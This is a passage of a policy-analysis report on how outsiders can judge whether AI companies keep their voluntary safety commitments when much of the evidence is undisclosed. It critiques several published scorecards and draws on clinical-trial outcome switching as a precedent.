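# Judging whether AI developers keep their safety commitments when much of the record is missing

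## Safety commitments and the ways their outcomes go missing

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many public safety commitments. A commitment here means a developer's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something for safety. Most are voluntary. They cover matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and publishing the test results. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a developer has kept its commitments, because they see only part of what happens inside the company.

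Some commitments are easy to check because anyone can look for the promised document and its date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies undertook to publish a policy on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A promise that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 is harder to check. They said they would set up a "robust insider threat detection program" to stop staff from stealing or leaking model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone with a copy to run the model). Outsiders can't tell whether such a program exists unless the company gives some sign of it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents, up to the end of 2024, of the sixteen companies that eventually signed the White House commitments.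 They found that only Anthropic indicated it had such a program. The other fifteen may have had programs they didn't disclose, or they may have had none.

The share of its commitments that a developer keeps would be easy to calculate if every outcome were public, but outside assessments of compliance remain limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives several reasons: most of the companies' policies are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist.

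### Where the commitments come from

The White House commitments of 2023 were the first major set that leading AI companies gave to a government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised ways of telling AI-generated audio and images from real ones, public reports on each significant new model, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July version covers only those "more powerful than the current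 industry frontier". In September, as Wang and colleagues point out, the White House lowered this threshold to the signing company's own most advanced model. The companies also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force, but did not specify who decides when that has happened.

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database copy of the official text, contains eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first four, a company assesses the risks of its most advanced models, sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it will keep risks below them, and states what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The remaining paragraphs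 cover investment, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The transparency paragraph exempts information that would increase risk or is commercially sensitive "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company can therefore comply with that paragraph while disclosing little about how it carries out the others.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for such capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed that September. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks rely on if-then promises. The company tests its models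 against a capability threshold, such as giving significant help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company promises to tighten security for its weights and strengthen safeguards on its use. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Some frameworks now have legal force, since California requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to maintain one. Six developers signed a further commitment, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

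### Five codes for an outcome

An auditor compiling a track record must categorize every commitment. "Kept" and "broken" are not enough, so this report uses five codes.

A commitment is *kept* or *broken* when adequate evidence settles which. The Seoul deadline provides an example of each. Anthropic had a public framework well before the French summit, so it kept its promise. Mistral AI also signed in Seoul but broke its promise. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists it among the signatories that had not yet published a framework, and it was still absent from METR's count of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Some cases are less clear. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul text calls for a framework "focused on severe risks", so the auditor has to read both documents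 and decide whether they qualify.

*Undisclosed* is the code for a commitment that the company either kept or broke, where outsiders lack the evidence to tell which. The insider threat program is the standard example. Undisclosed commitments are easy to confuse with broken ones, especially in a scoring scheme with only two values. Wang and colleagues gave a company one point if they found sufficient public documentation and zero if they found inadequate documents or no relevant ones. They acknowledged that a company might satisfy a commitment without publishing any evidence, but a zero in their data still covers both broken and undisclosed commitments.

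*Undecidable* is the code for a commitment whose wording does not settle what would count as keeping it, even for someone with full access to the company. In the seventh White House commitment, the companies "commit generally" to several things, including advancing privacy and protecting children. Meta works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it also encrypts messages end to end on its platforms, which prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because they had decided to credit any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Another team could defend the opposite rule, and access to Meta's internal records would not settle which rule is right.

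A commitment is *not triggered* if its condition or deadline has not arrived, or if it does not apply to the company. Meta's framework, in the version that METR quoted in 2025, included a promise to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Until that happens, Meta has neither kept nor broken the promise. Similarly, the White House commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images does not apply to a company that makes neither. Counting such cases as successes inflates the result. The average score on that commitment was 92% across all sixteen companies, but 84% among the eight that develop audio or visual models.

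Some commitments fall between "not triggered" and "undisclosed". The company itself usually runs the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. If it publishes no results, outsiders do not know whether the commitment applies yet, let alone whether the company kept it. An auditor should label a commitment "not triggered" only when there is some evidence that its condition has not been met, and should flag the others because it is uncertain how many of them should be counted.

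### A hidden answer and no answer

An auditor tries to learn the *keep rate*, which is the share of triggered commitments that the developer kept. From the public record, the auditor can calculate the *resolved-only rate*, which is the share kept among commitments coded kept or broken. The two rates can differ substantially, and undisclosed and undecidable commitments contribute to the difference in different ways.

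Someone at the company knows whether an undisclosed commitment was kept, or could find out, and an inspector with the right access could classify it as kept or broken. It therefore belongs in the denominator of the keep rate even while its outcome is unknown. More access would not settle an undecidable commitment, because there is no standard to judge the facts against, and so there may be no answer to find.

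Leaving undecidable commitments out of the denominator rewards vagueness. The argument for doing so is that a rate should describe conduct, and it is unclear which conduct would keep these commitments. Suppose a developer has made 40 triggered commitments, of which it kept 20 and broke 10, and the other 10 are undecidable. Leaving those 10 out gives a keep rate of 20 in 30, or 67%. Including them, with no credit, gives 20 in 40, or 50%. A company that expected them to be left out could protect its record by wording its most demanding promises loosely.

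Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve frameworks and found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. They concluded that such vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Both ways of calculating the rate are acceptable, but the auditor should state which one they used and report the number of undecidable commitments next to the rate.

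An auditor can also try to shrink the category by writing a test for each vague phrase. For the promise to empower trust and safety teams, Wang and colleagues looked for an explicitly named team and for documents showing that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Such a test makes the question answerable but changes it slightly, because it measures the company against the researchers' reading of the promise, which the company never agreed to.

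### Three ways for outcomes to be missing

Statisticians have a standard framework for gaps like these, which goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. In this framework, why data are missing matters more than how much is missing. It applies to the undisclosed commitments because their outcomes exist but are missing from the record.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if nothing about a commitment affects whether its outcome becomes known. For example, an auditor with full access but little time might toss a coin for each commitment and investigate only those that come up heads. The skipped commitments would then differ from the investigated ones only by chance, so the resolved-only rate would be a fair estimate of the keep rate.

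The next term, *missing at random*, is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern. It means that the pattern depends only on things the auditor can observe, and that once the auditor accounts for them, kept and broken commitments are equally likely to have missing outcomes. For example, companies readily publish reports on what their models can do but say much less about security, sometimes for the good reason that details could help a thief. If the type of commitment fully explains the gaps, kept security commitments stay hidden as often as broken ones. The auditor can then calculate the share of commitments kept for each type, weight it by that type's share of the full list, and get the correct overall rate.

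Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the outcome affects whether it becomes known, even after the auditor has allowed for everything observed. For example, a company that promised an insider threat program has some reason to mention it if it built the program, and to say nothing if it let the plan lapse.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. A developer has 40 triggered commitments, 20 on reporting and 20 on security. It kept 16 of the reporting commitments and 8 of the security commitments, so the true keep rate is 24 in 40, or 60%. The table gives what an outsider would see if:

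- half of all outcomes came out regardless of type or result (completely at random);
- three quarters of reporting outcomes and one quarter of security outcomes came out (at random);
- three quarters of kept commitments and one quarter of broken ones came out, within each type (not at random).

| Missing | Visible as kept | Visible as broken | Resolved-only rate | Rate after weighting by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
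| Completely at random | 12 | 8 | 60% | 60% |
| At random | 14 | 6 | 70% | 60% |
| Not at random | 18 | 4 | 82% | 79% |

Weighting by type fully corrects the estimate in the middle row but barely improves the one in the last row, where the developer appears to keep four in five promises but actually keeps three in five.

A short formula gives the size of the error. Write *k* for the true keep rate, *r* for the resolved-only rate, *a* for the share of kept commitments whose outcome becomes public and *b* for the same share among broken ones. Then

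*r* / (1 − *r*) = [*k* / (1 − *k*)] × (*a* / *b*).

The odds of "kept" in the public record are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the last row of the table, *a*/*b* is 3, so true odds of 1.5 appear as 4.5. If kept and broken commitments come to light equally often, the ratio is 1 and the error disappears, however many outcomes are missing. If the ratio stays at 3, gathering more commitments of the same kind does not correct the error and makes the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

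Nobody can work out *a*/*b* from the public record. No test on the visible outcomes alone can distinguish missing at random from missing not at random, because the difference lies entirely in the outcomes nobody has seen. The auditor has to argue from what is known about how disclosure works. There are grounds for suspicion because, as Wang and colleagues observe, companies decide what to publish about their own behaviour, and of the eight White House commitments only the one on public reporting obliges them to publish such information. But secrecy about security could also hide good conduct, and a company that protects its weights very well may be the least willing to describe how. An auditor unwilling to assume anything about the hidden outcomes can only report a range, from the result if they were all bad to the result if they were all good.

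### Listing the commitments before looking at outcomes

All of these calculations require a full list of commitments, which an auditor has to draw up before looking at how any of them turned out. An auditor who starts from the outcomes will collect the promises that companies advertise keeping and the ones that journalists caught them breaking. That list will omit any promise that nobody has mentioned since it was made, so the auditor will not count its outcome as missing.

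The list needs a rule for what counts as a commitment. AI Lab Watch, a website that maintains a page of company commitments, urges developers to distinguish binding commitments from their plans for various situations. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, uses a broader rule. It counts a sentence if the company is the grammatical subject and the sentence contains a verb of commitment, anywhere from "must" down to "may" or "consider", or if the sentence describes a standing practice in the present tense. By that rule, the earlier versions it compared contained between 17 commitments (an English summary of the Korean company Naver's framework) and 73 (Anthropic's first policy). The broad rule suits a study of revisions, which needs to catch changes from "will" to "may", but it is less suited to calculating a keep rate. A company that writes "we may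 consider a pause" has complied whatever it does next, so a list full of such sentences would produce a high keep rate without any effort by the company.

A company's score also depends on how its promises are counted. The White House commitment on model weights covers limiting access to staff who need it, running an insider threat program and storing the weights securely. A company that does two of the three could be counted as breaking a single promise or as keeping two promises out of three. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with between two and seven for each commitment. Public reporting received seven, and rewards for outside reports of flaws received two. A company that fulfilled only the public reporting commitment would score 12.5% by commitment (one of eight) and 23% by indicator (seven of 30). Scoring by indicator happens to count public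 reporting most heavily, and that is the commitment whose fulfilment is easiest to see.

Zhu measured the effect of this choice on real frameworks, though for a different rate, the share of significant changes to a framework that the company's own account of the revision did not clearly identify. The share was 64% when Zhu counted each commitment separately. Zhu also grouped the same changes by section of the document. The share was 49% when a section counted as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it, and 58% when a section counted as unannounced if more than half of its changes were unannounced. Language models did much of the coding and no human coded independently of the author, so the exact levels should be treated with caution. The differences between the three figures come from the grouping, since all three use the same codes.

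Overlap between documents raises the same difficulty. The Seoul text restates most of the White House list, including the promise to protect unreleased weights against insiders, and companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both. An auditor who combines the two texts has to decide whether to count that promise once or twice. Counting it twice doubles its effect on the assessment, even though outsiders can hardly check whether companies keep it.

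The auditor must also decide which version of a text counts. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the September 2023 version to version 3.4. An auditor who reads only the latest version will miss promises dropped from earlier ones and, as Zhu notes, will accept every unannounced change as the new baseline. It is safer to record when each commitment was in force and judge conduct against the text that applied at the time.

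## Scorecards built from public documents

An auditor who has a list of commitments must then find out whether the companies kept each one. The easiest evidence to obtain is what they publish, such as policy pages, research papers and the reports that accompany new models. Several groups have used these documents to score or grade companies so that readers can compare them. Anyone can check these scorecards, because most of the evidence is public. But the scorers find nothing on many commitments, and they need a rule for what to record in those cases.

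### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 pairs to score. They wrote criteria for each indicator. For example, to earn the point for limiting access to model weights, a company had to indicate that only staff who need the weights for their jobs can access them. Restrictions on access to data or code did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the team looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024, which for OpenAI was o1.

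Two members of the team independently scored every pair and justified each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. That is moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree on about half. The whole team then discussed the other 117 pairs and settled on a score for each. They traced the disagreements mainly to vague wording in the commitments, doubts about how a promise applied to a particular company, and differences in how much detail the companies published.

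The preprint of the study gives an average score of 53.3%, and the version published in conference proceedings in October 2025 gives 52%. In the preprint, OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points. The preprint also contains a table of every score, showing where the points came from.

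### What a zero can mean

A company can score zero by breaking a promise or by keeping it without publishing evidence, so the meaning of a zero depends on the promise. Of the 224 zeros in the preprint's table, 40 are for the seven indicators on public reporting. The companies had promised to publish something, so a zero is correct if they published nothing. Another 21 zeros are for rewards to outsiders who report flaws. These are almost as easy to judge, because an unpublicized reward would attract few reports. Most of the remaining 163 zeros are for promises that a company could keep without telling the public.

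Salesforce, for example, stated that it had conducted 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it received a zero for internal red-teaming because the team found no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. The zero shows only that Salesforce did not report covering all three areas, so the exercises may still have covered them.

The indicator for sharing information with governments required companies to share more than was already public, but it also required public evidence that they had done so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, because both had announced agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. A company that privately briefed officials about a dangerous capability would have scored zero despite keeping its promise.

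The size of the error follows from two terms of the earlier formula, the true keep rate *k* and the share *a* of kept commitments that become public. If scorers count silence as failure, and every published claim of success is true, then

score = *k* × *a*.

The invented developer kept 24 of its 40 commitments, a true rate of 60%. If three quarters of the kept ones again became public, counting the silent cases as failures would give it a score of 18 in 40, or 45%, which is well below the true rate. Leaving the silent cases out gave 82% for the same record, which is too high.

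This formula doesn't include the share of broken commitments that come to light, so a company can't raise its score by hiding a broken promise. That is an advantage over the resolved-only rate. But the score rises with openness as well as with good conduct, so two companies that keep their promises equally often can get very different scores if one of them writes more about what it does.

This makes some of the study's comparisons hard to interpret. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues considered whether the first group had had more time to publish documents, but thought it more likely that its business practices fit the commitments better.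 The scores are also consistent with the possibility that these companies keep their promises no more often than the others and just publish more about safety.

### The argument for counting silence as failure

Wang and colleagues defend their rule by noting that one stated goal of the White House commitments was to increase public trust, and that a promise nobody can check does little to increase it. In their view, a company that makes a public commitment should also publish how it meets it, in a form that others can verify. They point to a web page where Anthropic matches its commitments to the actions it has taken, and argue that every major developer could do the same.

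The companies' own accounts give some support to a strict rule. Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to find flaws because it runs a bug bounty (a program that pays people who report security problems), but it did not say that the program covers its AI systems. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. The team counted that material as public reporting, since the point for sharing required something not already public. Scorers who gave companies the benefit of the doubt would be accepting claims like these.

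Security is the hardest case for the rule because publishing some details could help a thief. The team accepts this but notes that for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

That is a good argument for a duty to disclose, and it makes the scores a fair measure of how much compliance the companies have demonstrated. But a low score on weight security does not prove that a company's security is poor.

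### Points that companies did not earn

Other features of the scoring make companies look better than they should. For example, companies whose models produce no audio or images automatically received credit for watermarking, or marking AI-generated content. Anthropic received all four of its watermarking points this way. Without those four indicators, its score falls from 80% to 77% on the remaining 26.

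The effect on Palantir, a data-analysis company, was much larger. The team gave it the four points for watermarking, and also the three points for weight security because, as far as they knew, it does not develop frontier models. Half of Palantir's 14 points therefore came from promises that did not apply to it. Its score in the table is 47%, but it earned seven points, or 30%, on the 23 indicators that did apply.

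The scoring of Palantir also explains why the preprint gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%. In the text, eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks, which gives 17%. In the table, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 22.9%. It would be better to code the commitment as not triggered for Palantir and leave the company out of the average, which gives 18%. The published version's abstract uses 17%.

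At least 35 of the 256 points in the table went to companies for promises that did not apply to them. Without those cases, the share of points awarded falls from 53.3% to 49.7%.

Companies did not lose points for contradictory conduct either, as with Meta and child protection. The team also had to rely on what companies wrote about themselves. Anthropic received the point for an insider threat program because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that one exists, but a company that described a program it did not run could have earned the same point. The true keep rate could therefore be lower than the average score, even though the zeros for silence pull that score down.

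### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no criteria. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices in general, not only on whether they keep their commitments. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then gave the companies letter grades in the areas that matched their expertise, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published only the averages of their grades.

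The overall results are as follows, on a US scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
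| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute's written summary gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth. The C also appears in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering helped them directly, because participation is itself one of the indicators for information sharing. It also let them supply evidence they had not published. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, but the reviewers could also consider survey answers and related documents from Meta and Google DeepMind. However, companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from not answering. xAI did not answer for the first time since the first edition and fell from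 fourth place to seventh, but the reviewers also criticised it over gaps in its testing and reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of what outsiders can see, which makes it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It responds mainly by choosing indicators on which public evidence reveals meaningful differences. Companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their model weights, for example, so the Institute looked at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead. This avoids low grades that reflect only secrecy, but it leaves the grades with almost no information about whether companies protect their weights, which they promised the White House they would do.

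For the indicators that remained, the reviewers had no common rule about missing evidence, but in practice they usually graded a company that disclosed little about as low as one that had failed. When they graded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on governance, which includes the treatment of whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. All three received an F in governance. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral also received an F in risk assessment because, the institute explains, they offered little or nothing to assess.

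Three of the nine companies are Chinese, and the institute tried to limit one source of unfairness by telling the reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government regulates AI differently. It described the relevant Chinese rules for each area and let the reviewers decide how to take them into account.

Some of the index's errors favour the companies. The institute can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are true. On safety frameworks, the four companies without one got a little credit for signing safety commitments. Mistral was among them, even though it had broken its Seoul promise. Missing information is less of a problem when a company rewrites a promise in public, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did when they weakened their pledges to pause development.

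### When the promise is to publish

The Seoul commitments included a promise to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, which makes a company's failure to publish much easier to interpret. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of them had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. A failing grade is fair for a company that had published no policy at all, because publishing one was part of the commitment.

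Readers learn less from the grades about the companies that did publish. The grades mainly measure the quality of the written policies, and they cover implementation only where there is evidence of it. A company that wrote a good policy and ignored it would keep its grade until someone found out, so in this case the company benefits from staying silent. Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety frameworks have a similar limit. They calculated that a company could reach 54%, three times the current median, by adopting all the leading practices in its competitors' frameworks. The company could get most of the way to that score just by editing its own framework document.

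*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. It scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators, which cover matters such as training data, energy use and tests for risks. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, and the average score was about 41. Silence earns no point, and rightly so, because a company that discloses nothing is not transparent, whatever its reasons.

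As an exception, the team also gives the point to a company that says it lacks the information and names the party it would need to get it from. For example, a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider may not know how much energy they used. Auditors of safety commitments could borrow this idea and record separately the companies that explain why they can't discuss something.

The index's history also provides evidence about what companies leave undisclosed. For the first edition, in 2023, the team relied on information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports for the index, and fourteen did. On average, they released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Some of the new information was quite harmless, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data.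 These companies had agreed to take part, so they may have had more to reveal than the ones that refused. Still, they had been silent in large part because nobody had asked them in this way.

Scorers can also overlook existing documents. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports in *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) that seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues prepared reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed, and for an average of eight, the humans found information that the agent had missed. The agent also returned some irrelevant material, so experts had to check its findings.

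All thirteen companies then saw their draft scores. They clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. Not all of that increase came from correcting mistakes, since the team also encouraged companies to disclose more. But any scorecard based on a search of public documents will contain some zeros where evidence exists, and letting companies reply is an easy way to find these errors.

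The team contacted 23 developers and scored thirteen of them: the seven that agreed to write reports and six that did not but were included because of their importance. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and were not scored. If the unscored companies disclose less than the thirteen in the index, the average score of 41 is too high for the industry as a whole.

The table compares the four scorecards. The last column shows whether a reader who treats the score as a measure of how often companies keep their promises would estimate too high or too low.

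| Scorecard | Rule for missing evidence | Direction of the resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Zero, but full credit where the scorers judge that a promise does not apply | Too low where a company can keep a promise without publishing anything; too high where the promise does not apply |
| Future of Life Institute | Each reviewer decides; the institute leaves out some practices that companies rarely disclose | Usually too low for companies that disclose little; unknown for the practices left out |
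| The Midas Project | A missing policy counts as failure; missing evidence on implementation does not lower the grade | Little error on the promise to publish; too high if companies do not follow their policies |
| Wan and colleagues | Zero, unless the company states that it lacks the information and names the party it depends on | Too low, because the score measures disclosure and not conduct |

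## Clinical trials and climate targets as precedents

The people who compiled these scorecards could not check their scores of zero against what had happened inside the companies. Researchers in medicine and climate policy have come closer to making this kind of comparison. Medical researchers often have to announce in advance what a clinical trial will measure, and for some drugs a regulator holds results that never appeared in a journal. In climate policy, hundreds of companies stopped reporting on their targets for cutting emissions, but many kept publishing their emissions data, so outsiders could work out which of those had missed their targets.

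### How a trial registry works

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by assigning them at random to receive either the treatment or a comparison such as a placebo. The researchers choose one or a few *primary outcomes* by which they will mainly judge the treatment, and a longer list of *secondary outcomes*. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, the primary outcome might be heart attacks within two years, and the secondary outcomes might include blood pressure after six months.

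A trial registry is a public database in which researchers state these outcomes, and how and when they will measure each one, before the trial starts. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that opened in 2000. It listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Each entry has a date, and registries that meet the World Health Organization's standards also keep a history of changes. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling participants. An outsider can therefore find the last version of the entry from before the trial began, list its outcomes, and look for each one in the published paper.

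The date matters because some results look good by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if a useless drug would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If they test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who pick their primary outcome after seeing the data can therefore often pick one that looks significant only by chance.

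*Outcome switching* means reporting a different outcome from the one specified in advance, usually without saying so. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) sorts it into five forms, and *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) also includes changes to the measure. The examples in the table refer to the invented blood-pressure trial.

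| Form | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leave out a registered outcome | The paper does not mention heart attacks |
| Silent addition | Report a new outcome as if they had planned it | The paper reports on strokes, which the registry entry did not list |
| Demotion | Report a primary outcome as secondary | Heart attacks move to the secondary list |
| Promotion | Report a secondary outcome as primary | Blood pressure becomes the main result |
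| Changed timing | Measure the outcome at a different time | The paper counts heart attacks after one year |
| Changed measure | Keep the outcome's name but define it differently | "Heart attacks" now includes severe chest pain |

The last form is the hardest to notice, and it can greatly change a result. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 case study in which researchers reanalysed a single trial using eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio (the odds of bleeding in one group divided by the odds in the other) ranged from 0.23, a very large difference, to 0.94, almost no difference.

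Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, such as a measurement that turns out not to work. The CONSORT guidelines, a reporting standard that 585 journals endorse, allow such changes as long as the paper declares and explains them. As Prieto and colleagues stress, even an undeclared change doesn't prove that the researchers made it because of the results.

### How often trials change their primary outcome

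Jones and colleagues found 27 studies that compared registered outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, but the range was 0% to 100%. Some of the studies were very small (the one that found 100% covered a single trial), and most had a moderate to high risk of bias. The median was higher, at 41%, among studies that used only outcomes registered in advance, probably because researchers who register late can copy the outcomes they already plan to publish. A 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles, cited by Prieto and colleagues, also put the share at about a third.

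It is less clear how often researchers switch outcomes to get a better result. Eight of the 27 studies checked whether changes favoured statistically significant results, and in the median study, half of the changes that could be assessed did. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of 23 changes favoured significance, while Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found that only six of 16 did.

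Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, tried to measure how changing a trial's primary outcome alters the reported effects. They randomly sampled trial reports from 2011 to 2015, on any disease and from any journal, and could check 389 trials. In 130 of these (33%), the trial researchers had changed a primary outcome. The most common change was omission (66 trials), followed by a new outcome (40), different timing (17), demotion (6) and promotion (1).

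On average, trials that changed a primary outcome reported effects 16% larger than trials that didn't. However, the difference shrank to 4%, and was no longer statistically significant, when Chen and colleagues left out trials that compared more than two groups of patients. Trials whose researchers change an outcome may also differ from other trials in other ways. So there is good evidence that researchers often change primary outcomes, but weaker evidence about how much this inflates results.

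The 33% also leaves out the trials that nobody could check. Chen and colleagues had to drop 170 of 559 suitable reports (30%). Four of those trials had no registration, 92 were registered after the study ended, and 74 resembled undecidable commitments because their registrations had no clear primary outcome.

Other samples have the same problem. Pellat and colleagues examined 101 colorectal cancer trials, 49 of which were registered after the trial had started. They could not assess 15 trials because the paper or registry entry was too vague. They found switched primary outcomes in 23, and none of those papers mentioned the change.

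One of the reviews that Prieto and colleagues discuss seems to point the other way. Its reviewers looked for the registry entries or protocols (detailed plans) of 600 trials and found them for 123. They judged that 110 of those 123 had no risk of bias in how they reported the primary outcome. But researchers who document their plans well may be the most likely to follow them, so this finding is little evidence about the 477 trials without a record.

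### Asking journals for corrections

Most of these studies counted discrepancies long after publication. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked trials as they came out and asked the journals to correct the discrepancies. They examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsing its guidelines. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

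The trials' researchers specified 915 outcomes before starting, 97 primary and 818 secondary. Their papers left out 386 of these (42%) and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. They also mislabeled another five outcomes as primary or secondary. Following CONSORT, the team treated each time point as a separate outcome, so a change in timing could count as both an omission and an addition.

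Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. This is much higher than the usual figure of about a third because it includes secondary outcomes. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome entirely. The team did not judge whether the changes made the treatments look better, so its figures measure undeclared changes, not bias.

The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online.

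Many editors defended what they had published. Editors at *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance matters but is "not an altar at which to worship". Those at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited a lack of space, although papers in the sample had added an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes each. The *New England Journal*'s editors also said that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, and that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. Outsiders who relied on the list of endorsing journals would have believed the journal had made a commitment that its editors did not think it had made.

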